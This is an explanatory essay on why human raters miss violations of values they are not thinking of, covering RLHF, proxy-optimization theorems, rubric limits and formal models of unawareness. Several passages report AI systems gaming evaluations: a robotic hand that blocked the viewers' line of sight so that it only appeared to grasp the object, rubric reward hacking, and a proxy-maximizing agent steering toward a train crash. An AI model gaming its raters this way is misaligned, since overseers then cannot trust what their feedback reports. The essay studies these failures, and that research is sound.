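# Unknown unknowns in human evaluation: why people miss violations of values they do not yet have in mind

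## What it means to miss a violation of a value one does not have in mind

In human evaluation, people judge an output, a decision or a policy, usually by scoring it or by choosing the better of two. Developers of AI systems rely on it heavily, using people's ratings both to train chatbots and to test them. People judge by the considerations that come to mind, and nobody brings to mind everything they care about. A judge may approve an answer because it is accurate and well organised, even though it wrongs somebody in a way the judge would have minded had they thought of it.

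Ludwig Wittgenstein described a case of this kind in a note to section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). One person asks another to show the children a game. The other teaches them to play dice for money, and the first objects that he did not mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the man must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. He does not answer in the note, but the surrounding sections leave little doubt that Wittgenstein's answer was no. He argues there that people use the word "game" perfectly well without having drawn a boundary around it.

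The man who objects is the evaluator, the term for the person, panel or computer program that issues the verdict. A dimension is a single respect in which an output can be better or worse, such as the game's suitability for children or how much fun it is. The dice game is a violation because it falls short on a dimension that the evaluator values. Falling short on a dimension he would come to value also counts as a violation, though that case is harder. A dimension is salient when the evaluator has it in mind while judging, so that it can affect the reported verdict as a reason.

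The man did not have gambling in mind when he gave the order, but he did when he learned about the dice, so he objected. This is a reason to ask people to react to examples rather than write instructions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveys what can go wrong when developers train AI systems on people's ratings. It lists as one of the method's strengths that people can identify good behaviour more easily than they can specify it.

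In a slightly different version of the story, the man watches the children throw dice for pennies, checks that they understand the rules and that nobody is bored, and goes away satisfied. He dislikes gambling as much as before, and the coins are in plain view, but his objection to gambling does not occur to him. He has missed a violation of a value that he does not have in mind.

Evaluators who have the relevant value in mind can still mistakenly approve a violation because they lack information. Casper and colleagues retell a case in which people judged from flat images whether a simulated robotic hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object. The viewers knew they wanted the hand to grasp the object, but they could not tell from the images whether it had.

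At other times the evaluator has the dimension in mind and has the facts, but still judges wrongly. In a 2022 study that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can make errors systematic, in which case adding more raters may not cancel them out.

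Each case called for different help. The people who judged the hand needed a second camera angle. The summary checkers needed more skill, or someone to point out the error. They already knew that accuracy mattered, so a reminder would not have helped. The man watching the dice only needed someone to name the dimension he had not considered. The line between these cases is not perfectly sharp, because a dimension can always be divided more finely. For example, a checker who overlooks a wrong date may have had accuracy in mind but not the accuracy of dates. A workable test is whether naming the dimension, without pointing to where the output falls short, changes the evaluator's verdict.

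The US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002. It refers to things that people do not know and do not know to ask about. A known unknown is a question they can ask but not yet answer, such as whether a summary is accurate. If an evaluator has not thought of privacy, whether the summary violates it is an unknown unknown.

### Forgotten, unnamed and unformed values

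A forgotten value is one that a person already holds but does not think of at the time, and accepts as soon as someone points it out. For example, someone booking a restaurant for a family reunion compares menus, prices and travel times, then reserves a table up two flights of stairs even though one of the guests uses a wheelchair. Anyone who mentions the stairs has said enough for the person to see the problem.

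A person who has no name for a value feels its violation as unease but has no concept or criterion to report. Suppose a manager reads a condolence letter her office has drafted for a colleague's widow. The facts are right and the tone is respectful, but she doesn't want to sign it and can't say why. Perhaps the trouble is that the letter dwells on how much the firm will miss his work. Her knowledge is like knowing how a clarinet sounds. Wittgenstein points out that there is nothing odd about being unable to say that, though it would be odd to know how many feet high Mont Blanc is and be unable to say so.

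An unformed value is one that a person would hold only after further experience, an argument or a new concept. For example, a father posts pictures of his small daughter online for years. A friend remarks that she might mind one day, and he finds this fussy. When she is fourteen and her classmates have found the pictures, he comes to think that children should have a say in what strangers can see of them. People can dispute whether the early posts already violated a value of his or whether he has acquired a new one.

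The simplest way to tell which case applies is to name the dimension and add nothing else. If the person agrees immediately, perhaps with some embarrassment, that suggests they had forgotten the value. If the value was unnamed, there should also be some earlier trace of it, such as a long pause or a low overall score with no reason attached. The father left no such trace and shrugged when the dimension was merely mentioned, and only the experience changed his verdict.

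These signs can mislead. People agree to suggestions out of politeness, or because agreeing makes them look decent, so an experimenter should also suggest a few respectable-sounding criteria that the output meets and see whether people say it fails those too. A harder problem is that the criterion that relieves someone's unease may not be the one that caused it. Wittgenstein imagines drawing a sharp picture to correspond to a blurred one. Several sharp rectangles would fit the same blurred red patch, and if the colours ran together completely, a circle or a heart would fit as well. He says that anyone who looks for definitions in ethics or aesthetics is in this position. He also says that if someone else drew a sharp boundary, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. If he is right, some people who seem to recover a forgotten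 value are making a new decision, and a person's feeling of having known the value all along is weak evidence that they did.

### How human feedback trains a model

A missed dimension does limited damage when a person reads and signs one letter, but it can do much more when a machine learns from people's judgments. Human feedback here means people's ratings or comparisons of AI outputs, which developers use to train or test a model. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper and colleagues break into three steps.

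1. The developer takes a model that can already generate text and samples outputs from it, typically two replies to the same prompt. A rater says which is better. In the survey's notation the feedback is y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x the example and ε random noise.
2. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to these ratings. It takes an output and returns a number, and the fitting procedure adjusts it until its numbers match the raters' verdicts as closely as possible.
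3. The developer adjusts the original model so that its outputs get high numbers from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model does the scoring in this step, in place of a person.

Suppose that privacy does not occur to the raters. Then y depends on privacy only through features that happen to correlate with it, and the reward model is not trained to penalize exposing people as such. If private details make a reply look more helpful, the reward model learns to score such replies higher, and the third step pushes the model to supply more of those details. If they make no difference, they should stay about as common as they were. If they make replies look worse, training removes them by luck.

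An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the first possibility can make violations more frequent. Suppose one draft in ten contains a third party's medical history, and the rater always finds such drafts more helpful. A rater who approves a single draft lets a violation through one time in ten. A system that writes sixteen drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one lets a violation through whenever at least one of the sixteen contains it, about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). RLHF changes the model instead of picking among drafts, but it also pushes the model toward drafts like these.

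Even if a minority of raters notice a violation, it may not help much. In a numerical example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always recognise that option A is worth 1, but they recognise that option B is worth 10 only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. A therefore wins 60% of head-to-head comparisons and the training signal favours it, even though B's average score is 4, counting the times evaluators miss its value. Similarly, most raters can favour an option for a slight convenience that all of them appreciate, despite a grave harm that only four in ten spot. Casper and colleagues add that developers usually treat disagreement among raters as noise, so training follows the majority.

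Testing will not reliably catch the problem either. Developers commonly check a reward model by training a system on it and asking people to rate the outputs, and Casper and colleagues point out that this test uses the same signal as the training. Raters who did not think of privacy the first time have no new reason to think of it the second time. Training can also remove the contrast that might have reminded them. Casper and colleagues warn that errors become difficult to correct once a model stops producing varied alternatives. If every reply contains somebody's medical history, comparing the replies will not draw raters' attention to privacy.

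All of this follows from rewarding approval instead of what approval is supposed to indicate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns the use of AI systems to do alignment research, likewise warns that direct training on human feedback is not sufficient for tasks that are hard to supervise, because human approval does not indicate correctness. This applies both when evaluators judge badly and when they miss a consideration. The two are indistinguishable in training because both produce a favourable rating.

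### Where accounts of human supervision put the problem

The 2023 survey is by now a piece of history, though reinforcement learning from people's preferences is still a typical way to shape AI systems. It sorts problems by the stage of training at which they arise, and labels each one tractable, if better practice within RLHF could address it, or fundamental, if overcoming it would take a different method. A more recent list starts from the limits of human supervisors. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, name five bottlenecks:

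- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and are in dispute
- attention that runs short when there is a great deal to check
- weakness at counterfactual reasoning, that is, at working out what would happen if things were different
- checking that reaches only as far as the supervisor's own expertise

Neither list has a separate entry for a consideration that the evaluator does not have in mind. Forgotten values fit best under limited attention, which appears in both lists and which Casper and colleagues classed as tractable. The dice example could also go under counterfactual reasoning, if the man failed to picture what the children might do next with their pennies. Unformed values are harder to place. They do not fit the entry on disputed values, because a dispute needs somebody who already holds the value. A closer match is the survey's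 remark that people's preferences depend on context and evolve over time, which is labelled "fundamental". So the same problem, that the rater did not think of something, can be tractable or fundamental under the 2023 division, depending on whether the value was forgotten or had yet to form.

AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists "moral blind spots" among the reasons raters might introduce systematic error. It also proposes weighting ratings by the raters' confidence. This looks unpromising for blind spots and could even backfire, since a rater who has not thought of gambling has no doubts about it to report. The agenda's proposal to let raters talk to each other first seems more promising, provided that one of them has thought of gambling.

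The agenda also rests on the assumption that each output has a true quality that is knowable in theory. This fits the restaurant and arguably the letter of condolence. It fits less well with the father's photographs and with *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal in which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human values as latent, dependent on context and changing over time, and ask what human feedback signals measure.

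### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The claim that people miss these violations has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, people cannot register a violation on a dimension that is not salient to them, so their scores, choices and sense of unease are the same as they would have been without it. In the weak version, people may well register the violation but cannot report it on the evaluation form they are given.

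The strong form needs care because, if a salient dimension is one that can affect the verdict as a reason, then a dimension that is not salient supplies no reason by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can test whether the violation affects anything else, such as an overall score. They can also measure how often encountering a violation immediately makes the dimension salient, as the dice did for Wittgenstein's man. If that happened nearly every time, the strong form would hardly matter in practice.

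Whether the weak form of missing occurs depends on what raters are able to record. When raters must choose among fixed labels, Casper and colleagues note, the labels may not cover what is needed to describe the output, and a learning system can then misread the answer of a rater who had an unlisted option in mind. A choice between two drafts leaves no room for reasons, but the manager with the letter of condolence could still pick the other draft. If she had a rubric (a written list of criteria with a score for each) that covered only facts and tone, she might have to give full marks, and less of what she noticed would be recorded. In the restaurant case a rubric would work better than a simple choice, because a line about access would have drawn attention to the stairs.

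The strong form is necessarily true of a program that only applies a fixed list of criteria, because a violation that changes none of the listed scores cannot change the verdict. The manager would not sign a letter even though it passed on facts and tone, which is a reason to doubt that people work the same way.

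## What a fixed set of criteria cannot detect

A program with a fixed list of criteria misses any violation that leaves the listed scores unchanged. The three steps below explain why, and what would have to be true of people for them to miss such violations too.

1. The evaluator turns each output x into a list of features φ(x), such as accuracy 4 and clarity 3.
2. The verdict depends on x only through that list, so v(x) = g(φ(x)) for some rule g.
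3. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)), and x and x′ get the same verdict, whatever else differs between them.

A better rule g does not help, because the first step has already removed the difference between the two outputs. Even if the evaluator is noisy, both outputs have the same chance of each verdict. Step 2 is the premise that can fail, since a person may respond to features that are not on the list.

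### Why more raters do not help

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 outputs violate somebody's privacy but are otherwise as good as the rest, and that every rater judges only accuracy and clarity. Three raters won't catch any of the violations, and neither will 300. Averaging over 300 raters instead of three cancels more of their random errors and makes the average score about ten times as precise, but the score still measures only accuracy and clarity. A few of the 50 may get low scores by chance, but no more often than outputs without violations do.

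Now suppose that 20 of the 50 are also less clear than the others. Raters who score clarity can catch those 20, while the other 30 still pass. This is useful but unreliable, because the raters are marking down the writing and not the privacy violation. If a developer responded by making the outputs clearer, all 50 would pass. The link between clarity and privacy may also disappear when the task changes. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of bullet points, which might accompany correct answers in the training data but be irrelevant to the quality of an abstract mathematical proof.

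A larger panel helps if its members think of different things. If each rater has an independent 1% chance of thinking of privacy, the chance that at least one does is about 3% with three raters and 95% with 300. Someone then has to take a lone objection seriously instead of averaging it away. The 95% is optimistic because raters with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things. Giving everyone the same rubric may further reduce the variety in what they notice. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that telling judges what to attend to also permits them to ignore everything else.

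### What optimization adds

If an evaluator misses 50 violations in 1,000 outputs, the number stays at 50, but optimizing for the evaluator's score can increase it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when the resulting harm is unlimited. Their starting point has a precedent in economics, where contracts routinely fail to cover every eventuality. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, because both are limited in how well they can translate what they intend into something they can implement.

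In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can mention only J of them in the goal she gives a machine. Her utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint C limits which states of the world are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what C allows. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The machine keeps raising a proxy, a score that depends only on the J mentioned attributes, towards its highest feasible value.

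Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

A small example illustrates what can be lost when a score omits an attribute. Someone divides 12 units of effort among three attributes, but the score covers only the first two. In one version, the true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. In the other, it is the sum of their natural logarithms.

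| Effort on the three attributes | Score, roots | True value, roots | Score, logarithms | True value, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| 6, 6, 0 (the limit) | 4.90 | 4.90 | 3.58 | falls without bound |

Starting from 2, 2, 8, optimizing the score at first raises the true value too, because the first two attributes were short of effort. Past the even split, the score keeps rising but the true value falls. With square roots, the score rises another 22%, from 4.00 to 4.90, while the true value falls 18%, from 6.00 to 4.90. Someone who watches only the score sees improvement at every step in the table.

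With square roots the loss stops there, since an attribute that gets no effort contributes zero, which is its minimum. With logarithms, each further cut to the third attribute lowers the true value by more than the last, and the true value can fall without limit. The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* covers this second case. For any utility level u, however low, if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing any continuous proxy that rises with each mentioned attribute eventually brings utility down to u or below. This holds regardless of which attributes are mentioned and how the proxy is optimized.

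This guarantee holds if and only if, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a change that goes far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is infeasible or has low utility. The logarithmic example meets this condition because no attribute can take more than 12 units, so high values on some attributes cannot offset a very low value on another. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. Under some further technical assumptions, the condition is met if sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as an attribute grows.

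One example of the model is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they build the score from the first two, which are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this score, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. It ends below where it started for every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen, so choosing a different pair would not have prevented the loss.

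The assumption that every attribute competes for the same resources may not always hold. Leaving a stranger's medical history out of a reply may take no resources away from other attributes, and the theorem applies only where a violation improves something that the score rewards.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a milder version of the same trade-off in training. In the rubrics it analyses, most of the reward goes to things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little goes to things it should avoid. Models made large gains on the first kind of criterion, but their scores on the second stayed flat or declined. This imbalance matters for missed values because a violation is very often something the response should have avoided.

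A system that optimizes only a little may stay in the top rows of the table, where score and true value rise together. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a different model, in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, maximizing even a crude proxy can make things better than they are now.

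Even a complete list of attributes would not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) reports Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that leave attributes out, whereas a proxy could respond to every attribute and still oversimplify. The paper then identifies a condition under which such a proxy can be catastrophic.

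In a simpler model from the same paper, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. People value three of the states at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which the trains crash, at 0.0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0. It passes a test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the states and, if it is a powerful enough optimizer, then steers toward the crash. This happens even though people already know that crashes are bad.

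### Remedies that the same model allows

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, which is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its current level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy values the mentioned attributes as the person does. In the example, this would prevent the slide from 4, 4, 4 to 6, 6, 0. It would also prevent the useful move from 2, 2, 8 to 4, 4, 4, because that move takes effort away from the third attribute. The larger difficulty, which they acknowledge, is getting a machine to leave many unlisted attributes unchanged.

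Another remedy is to let the person change the goal as she watches what happens. This achieves nothing in the worst case, in which the machine destroys a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the best she can do is switch it off at once. Changing the goal can help if the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up an unmentioned attribute only as far as the proxy benefits. The person should then mention the J attributes to which her utility is currently most sensitive, so that small improvements in the proxy also raise her utility. At 2, 2, 8 she would mention the first two. At 4, 4, 4 her utility is equally sensitive to all three, so improving the proxy is no longer guaranteed to help and she should stop. The machine must also move slowly enough for her to intervene in time.

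Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine trades one off against the other while keeping everything else fixed. This procedure converges on the best feasible state if utility is concave and the constraint is convex (roughly, if each further increase in an attribute adds less value and uses more resources than the last).

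All the interactive remedies require the person to know, at each review, how much she cares about every attribute, including those she has not mentioned. The model limits how many attributes she can include in the goal, but not how many she can think of. Regular reviews could therefore recover a forgotten value if the damage reminds her of it. The proofs offer little help with a value she has not yet formed, because she has no existing concern to draw on.

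### A reward that no weighted score can track

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the goal leaves something out. The survey by Chen and colleagues credits Gupta and colleagues with proving that every finite set of criteria fails for some task. Gupta and colleagues present this as a supporting argument in a paper about a method in which a language model writes new criteria for each query before scoring the answers.

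A criterion in the proof is a rule that assigns a number to each pair of query and response, and a rubric score is a weighted sum of n criteria plus a constant:

α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ + β

For any finite set of criteria, there is a possible true reward R that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of the criteria scores. The rubric's best prediction of R is then R's average for every output. The mean squared error of that prediction is the variance of R, the same as if nobody had looked at the outputs.

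The proof is geometric. After subtracting each criterion's average, we can treat the criteria as vectors, with two vectors at right angles when their covariance is zero. The n criteria span at most n dimensions. If there are enough different outputs, the space of possible rewards has more than n dimensions, so it contains a nonzero vector at right angles to all n criteria, and R can be that vector.

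A rubric can include every relevant criterion and still fail to measure quality because it combines them badly. Suppose a rubric records whether a request is harmless and whether the reply is detailed, and that the four combinations are equally common. A good reply is detailed if the request is harmless and withholds detail if it is not. Half of the replies are then good whether they are detailed or vague, and whether the request is harmless or harmful. So no weighted sum of the two criteria correlates with quality, but anyone who considers both together can judge every reply correctly.

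The argument about features is that some differences are invisible whatever rule is used to combine the features. The theorem from Gupta and colleagues covers only weighted sums, which cannot track some rewards, even some that depend only on what is in the rubric.

Chen and colleagues' theorem also shows only that there is a reward the rubric misses entirely. It does not show that people's actual values resemble that reward. They claim that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward approaches zero. The theorem does not imply this, because it contains no probability distribution over rewards.

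If we assume that the true reward points in a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, ten criteria would on average account for 1% of its variance. But people who write rubrics do not choose criteria at random, and what they want from an answer is not a random direction. Gupta and colleagues are more careful than the survey on this point. They present their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that such criteria perform poorly in complex real-world settings.

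Their case for writing new criteria for each query is weaker still. The claim that this avoids the problem is an informal conjecture with a proof sketch, and it assumes that the model finds a suitable new criterion. A model that never produces a criterion about privacy could write new criteria for every query and still miss privacy violations.

### What feedback can reveal if the evaluator's beliefs are known

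When an evaluator misses a violation in one output, it may still be possible to infer it from her verdicts on others. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study when this is possible. They assume that she gives each feature of behaviour a fixed weight, based on how much she likes or dislikes it, and values the behaviour by the weighted sum of its features. Her feedback applies those weights to the features she believes are present, which may differ from those actually present. A developer who knew what she believed could attribute her verdict to the behaviour she thought she saw. With the simulated robotic hand, the developer would learn that she approves of grasping the object, not of blocking her view of it.

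One of their examples concerns computer code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four blocks of code and believes that none has a vulnerability, though one does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her weights are −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity. She gives the vulnerable block a score of 3, because validity is the only one of the four features she sees in it. She would have given the same four scores if her weight on vulnerabilities were +5. Her feedback therefore gives no information about that weight, and a developer who tries to infer her values from it may reward vulnerabilities.

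If a fifth block is valid but has a vulnerability that she notices, she scores it −2. Since validity alone is worth 3, the developer can work out that a vulnerability is worth −5. The developer can then correct the score of the block she misjudged from 3 to −2, even though she never noticed its vulnerability.

The general result describes what remains unknown after the evaluator has given all her feedback. E is the table of features she believes the outputs have, with a row for each output she saw. If multiplying E by a change in her weights gives zero, that change leaves all her feedback the same, so feedback cannot rule it out. The remaining ambiguity is the set of differences such changes make to the value of actual behaviour. It vanishes, for instance, if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of E's rows. Outside knowledge can sometimes make up for missing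 feedback. In an example about children's stories, a developer who already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons, and vice versa, needs one fewer story.

In the mathematics, an evaluator who lacks the skill to spot a vulnerability and one who has not thought of security both have a zero in the same place. If evaluators have only forgotten a value, a single output that brings it to mind can correct their judgments of all the others. This would be a reason to show raters a few blatant violations along with ordinary outputs.

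To use the method, however, the developer has to know which features matter to the evaluator, which of them each output has, and which she believes it has. Lang and Forré concede that nobody has an explicit specification of a person's feature set. They tentatively propose using the internal representations of a large AI model instead, in the hope that these are rich enough to express a person's concepts as weighted combinations of them, but they do not test this. Even if it worked, it would recover only the weights that the evaluator already places on features. The father who saw nothing wrong with posting pictures of his small daughter placed no weight on her consent, so the method could not have inferred one.

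### Whether the argument binds people as tightly as rubrics

A person's overall preference may depend on features that the evaluation form leaves out. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers evaluated work on 30 legal tasks, both by scoring it against expert-written rubrics and by choosing the better of two versions. An AI model had written each piece of work at three intended levels of quality. The rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, averaged 0.908 for the choices between pairs and 0.150 for the rubric scores. The choices also took less than half the time.

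The experiment does not establish whether the lawyers' preferences contained considerations that the rubrics had left out. Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics can miss tacit qualities that experienced evaluators recognize but find hard to list. But the lawyers may also have done better with pairs because comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, notes that the lawyers agreed with each other only moderately when they used the rubrics. AI graders also did better with pairs, so the advantage does not depend on a lawyer's experience.

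The difference is also smaller for single judgments, where the corresponding figures are 0.669 and 0.542. The levels differed in general quality, and nobody planted a violation of a value that the lawyers were unlikely to think of.

Research on medical decisions tests the premise more directly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes checking whether an expert's predictions still carry information about the outcome among cases with identical recorded features. If they do, the expert is using something that no algorithm could extract from those features. Emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding appeared to be using information unavailable to a standard screening tool. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) turn the idea into a method that consults people on cases that an algorithm cannot tell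 apart. They find that human judgment can improve predictions on specific cases even where algorithms are better on average.

These physicians were not limited to the recorded features, so step 2 of the argument was false of them if φ means the written list. But they may still have known what they were responding to, such as something a patient had told them. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) adds that an expert who outperforms a class of models may have extra information, or may combine the same information using a rule outside that class, as in the example of harmless and harmful requests. In either case, the expert could have in mind every consideration they use.

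People can also bring considerations from outside a rubric into their scores. Yang and colleagues mention halo effects, in which a rater's overall impression affects the marks for individual criteria. For example, the manager with the letter of condolence might express her unease by marking down its tone, even if the tone is not the problem. A program that computes each criterion separately could not include an outside concern in this way.

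Researchers could adapt the physicians' test to values. They would collect pairs of outputs that score equally on every written criterion, where one output in each pair violates a value the raters have not mentioned. If the raters preferred the other output more than half the time but could not name the violation when asked afterwards, that would count against the strong form of the claim. Studies of people whose criteria change as they grade come closer to this test than the legal and medical experiments do.

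## Whether one can reason about considerations one has not thought of

An evaluator who knows that her list of considerations is probably incomplete might try to allow for the gaps, much as an engineer builds in a margin for loads that nobody has measured. Economists, logicians and philosophers who study unawareness ask how far this can work. Being unaware of a possibility means not having it in mind at all.

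### How unawareness differs from low probability

Suppose a clinic employs a rater to review a chatbot's replies before they go to patients. She thinks there is a 1% chance that a reply reveals another patient's details, and such a leak would cost the clinic €10,000. The expected loss is €100, so a €20 check for leaks is worth making. A rater who has not thought of leaks has no probability to multiply by the cost. She has not set the probability at zero either, because that would mean she was certain the reply leaks nothing, and she has no opinion about that.

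In the handbook chapter *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. He treats awareness as symmetrical: someone who can think that a mould has antibiotic properties can also think that it does not. By contrast, the probabilities of a claim and its negation move in opposite directions, so if the rater lowers her probability of a leak, she raises her probability of no leak. If she is unaware of leaks, she has neither possibility in mind.

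The difference is easy to miss because asking someone about a possibility can make them aware of it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS, in the sense that she did not foresee that such a disease could exist. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. Likewise, asking the rater how likely a leak is makes her aware of leaks before she answers.

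### Why the usual model of knowledge leaves no room for it

Economists usually model knowledge with a state space, the set of all the ways the world might be. Each of these is a state, and an event is a set of states, such as all those in which a reply leaks something. A person knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. The model represents ignorance easily, since a rater who cannot tell whether a reply leaks something considers possible some states in which it does and some in which it does not.

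To represent unawareness, the model would need someone who does not know something and does not know that she does not know it. Dekel and colleagues try this with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. If a man breaks in at night, the dog barks, and if a strange dog gets in, the cat howls. One night there is silence. Holmes infers that there was no intruder, but Watson infers nothing and still considers all three states possible. He does not know whether a man broke in, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because in one of the states he considers possible, the dog barks and he does know.

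In this model, Watson seems unaware of a burglar but also counts as aware of being unaware of one, as if he could name what he had failed to think of. The model identifies every event by the states in which it occurs. Watson is unaware of a burglar only in the state with no intruder, so "Watson is unaware of a burglar" and "there was no intruder" are the same event. Watson is aware of that event because he always knows that he does not know there was no intruder.

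Dekel and colleagues prove that the trouble is general. They place three conditions on a person who is unaware of an event E:

- **Plausibility:** she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- **KU introspection:** she can never know that she is unaware of E.
- **AU introspection:** she is also unaware of being unaware of E.

They combine these with necessitation, the assumption that a person knows whatever is true in every state. It follows that nobody is ever unaware of anything.

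To see why, suppose that the rater is unaware of leaks. By AU introspection, she is unaware of being unaware of them. Plausibility applies to that unawareness too, so she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of leaks. But by KU introspection, "she does not know that she is unaware of leaks" is true in every state. There is then something true in every state that she does not know, which contradicts necessitation. With K for knowing, U for being unaware and Ω for the set of all states, the proof is one line:

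U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

An obvious response is to stop assuming that people know everything that is true in every state. Dekel and colleagues instead assume only that anyone who is aware of leaks knows the trivial truths about them, such as that a reply that leaks is a reply that leaks. This is little better, because it implies that anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. A rater who had not thought of leaks could not even know what language the reply was in. All trivial truths hold in the same states, so the model treats them as a single event, and someone who fails to know one of them fails to know them all.

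The theorem is about models, and people do fail to think of things. But it suggests a problem with the advice to list every way an output could go wrong and assign each a probability. To follow that advice perfectly, a rater would have to be already aware of every possible state.

Some later authors think Dekel and colleagues overstated their case. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that a person with real gaps in awareness violates necessitation, so nobody can use that assumption to refute the standard model. He proposes a revised version that allows for such gaps. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can represent two of them but may be inadequate for the third. The disagreement is over which mathematics to use. In any of these models, a person who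 satisfies KU introspection cannot know what in particular she is unaware of.

### Models that make room for it

Ten years earlier, in 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had published a model that avoids the problem. As Schipper explains it, the model gives each person a list of the statements she is aware of, which can vary from state to state. She explicitly knows a statement if it is on her list and is true in every state she considers possible. If it is true in all those states but not on her list, she knows it only implicitly. "The reply is accurate or it is not" and "the reply leaks or it does not" are both true in every state, but a rater can have only the first on her list. She then explicitly knows one trivial truth but not the other, which the standard model did not allow.

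The term "implicit knowledge" fits the case of the person who booked an upstairs table for a guest in a wheelchair. They knew enough to see the problem but did not think about access.

Many models also assume that someone who is aware of every part of a statement is aware of the whole. Schipper points out that this assumption can be wrong, since people sometimes fail to connect their thoughts. For example, the rater might think of a patient's diagnosis and of the patient's employer, who pays for the service, without thinking of the employer reading the diagnosis. A checklist with a line for each might not prompt her to connect them.

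Dekel and colleagues sketch another solution, in which some states describe the world as the person sees it. In those states, a statement she is unaware of is neither true nor false. Economists have since built models with several state spaces, some of which have a larger vocabulary for describing the world than others. An analyst can use a space with a larger vocabulary to describe what the rater is missing, while the rater reasons in one with a smaller vocabulary.

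In Schipper's main example, two people each know of something the other has not thought of. A firm is worth $100 per share. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower that value by $20, and he knows that a potential buyer is unaware of it. The buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20, and she knows that the owner is unaware of it. Neither can name what they have missed themselves. This is the formal case for a second evaluator, who can point out what the first has missed as long as she has not missed it too.

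### What a discovery should do to existing beliefs

When an evaluator thinks of a new possibility, she has to fit it in with what she already believed. The standard Bayesian rule applies when she learns that a possibility she had already considered is true or false, but not when she adds a new one. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratios between them stay the same.

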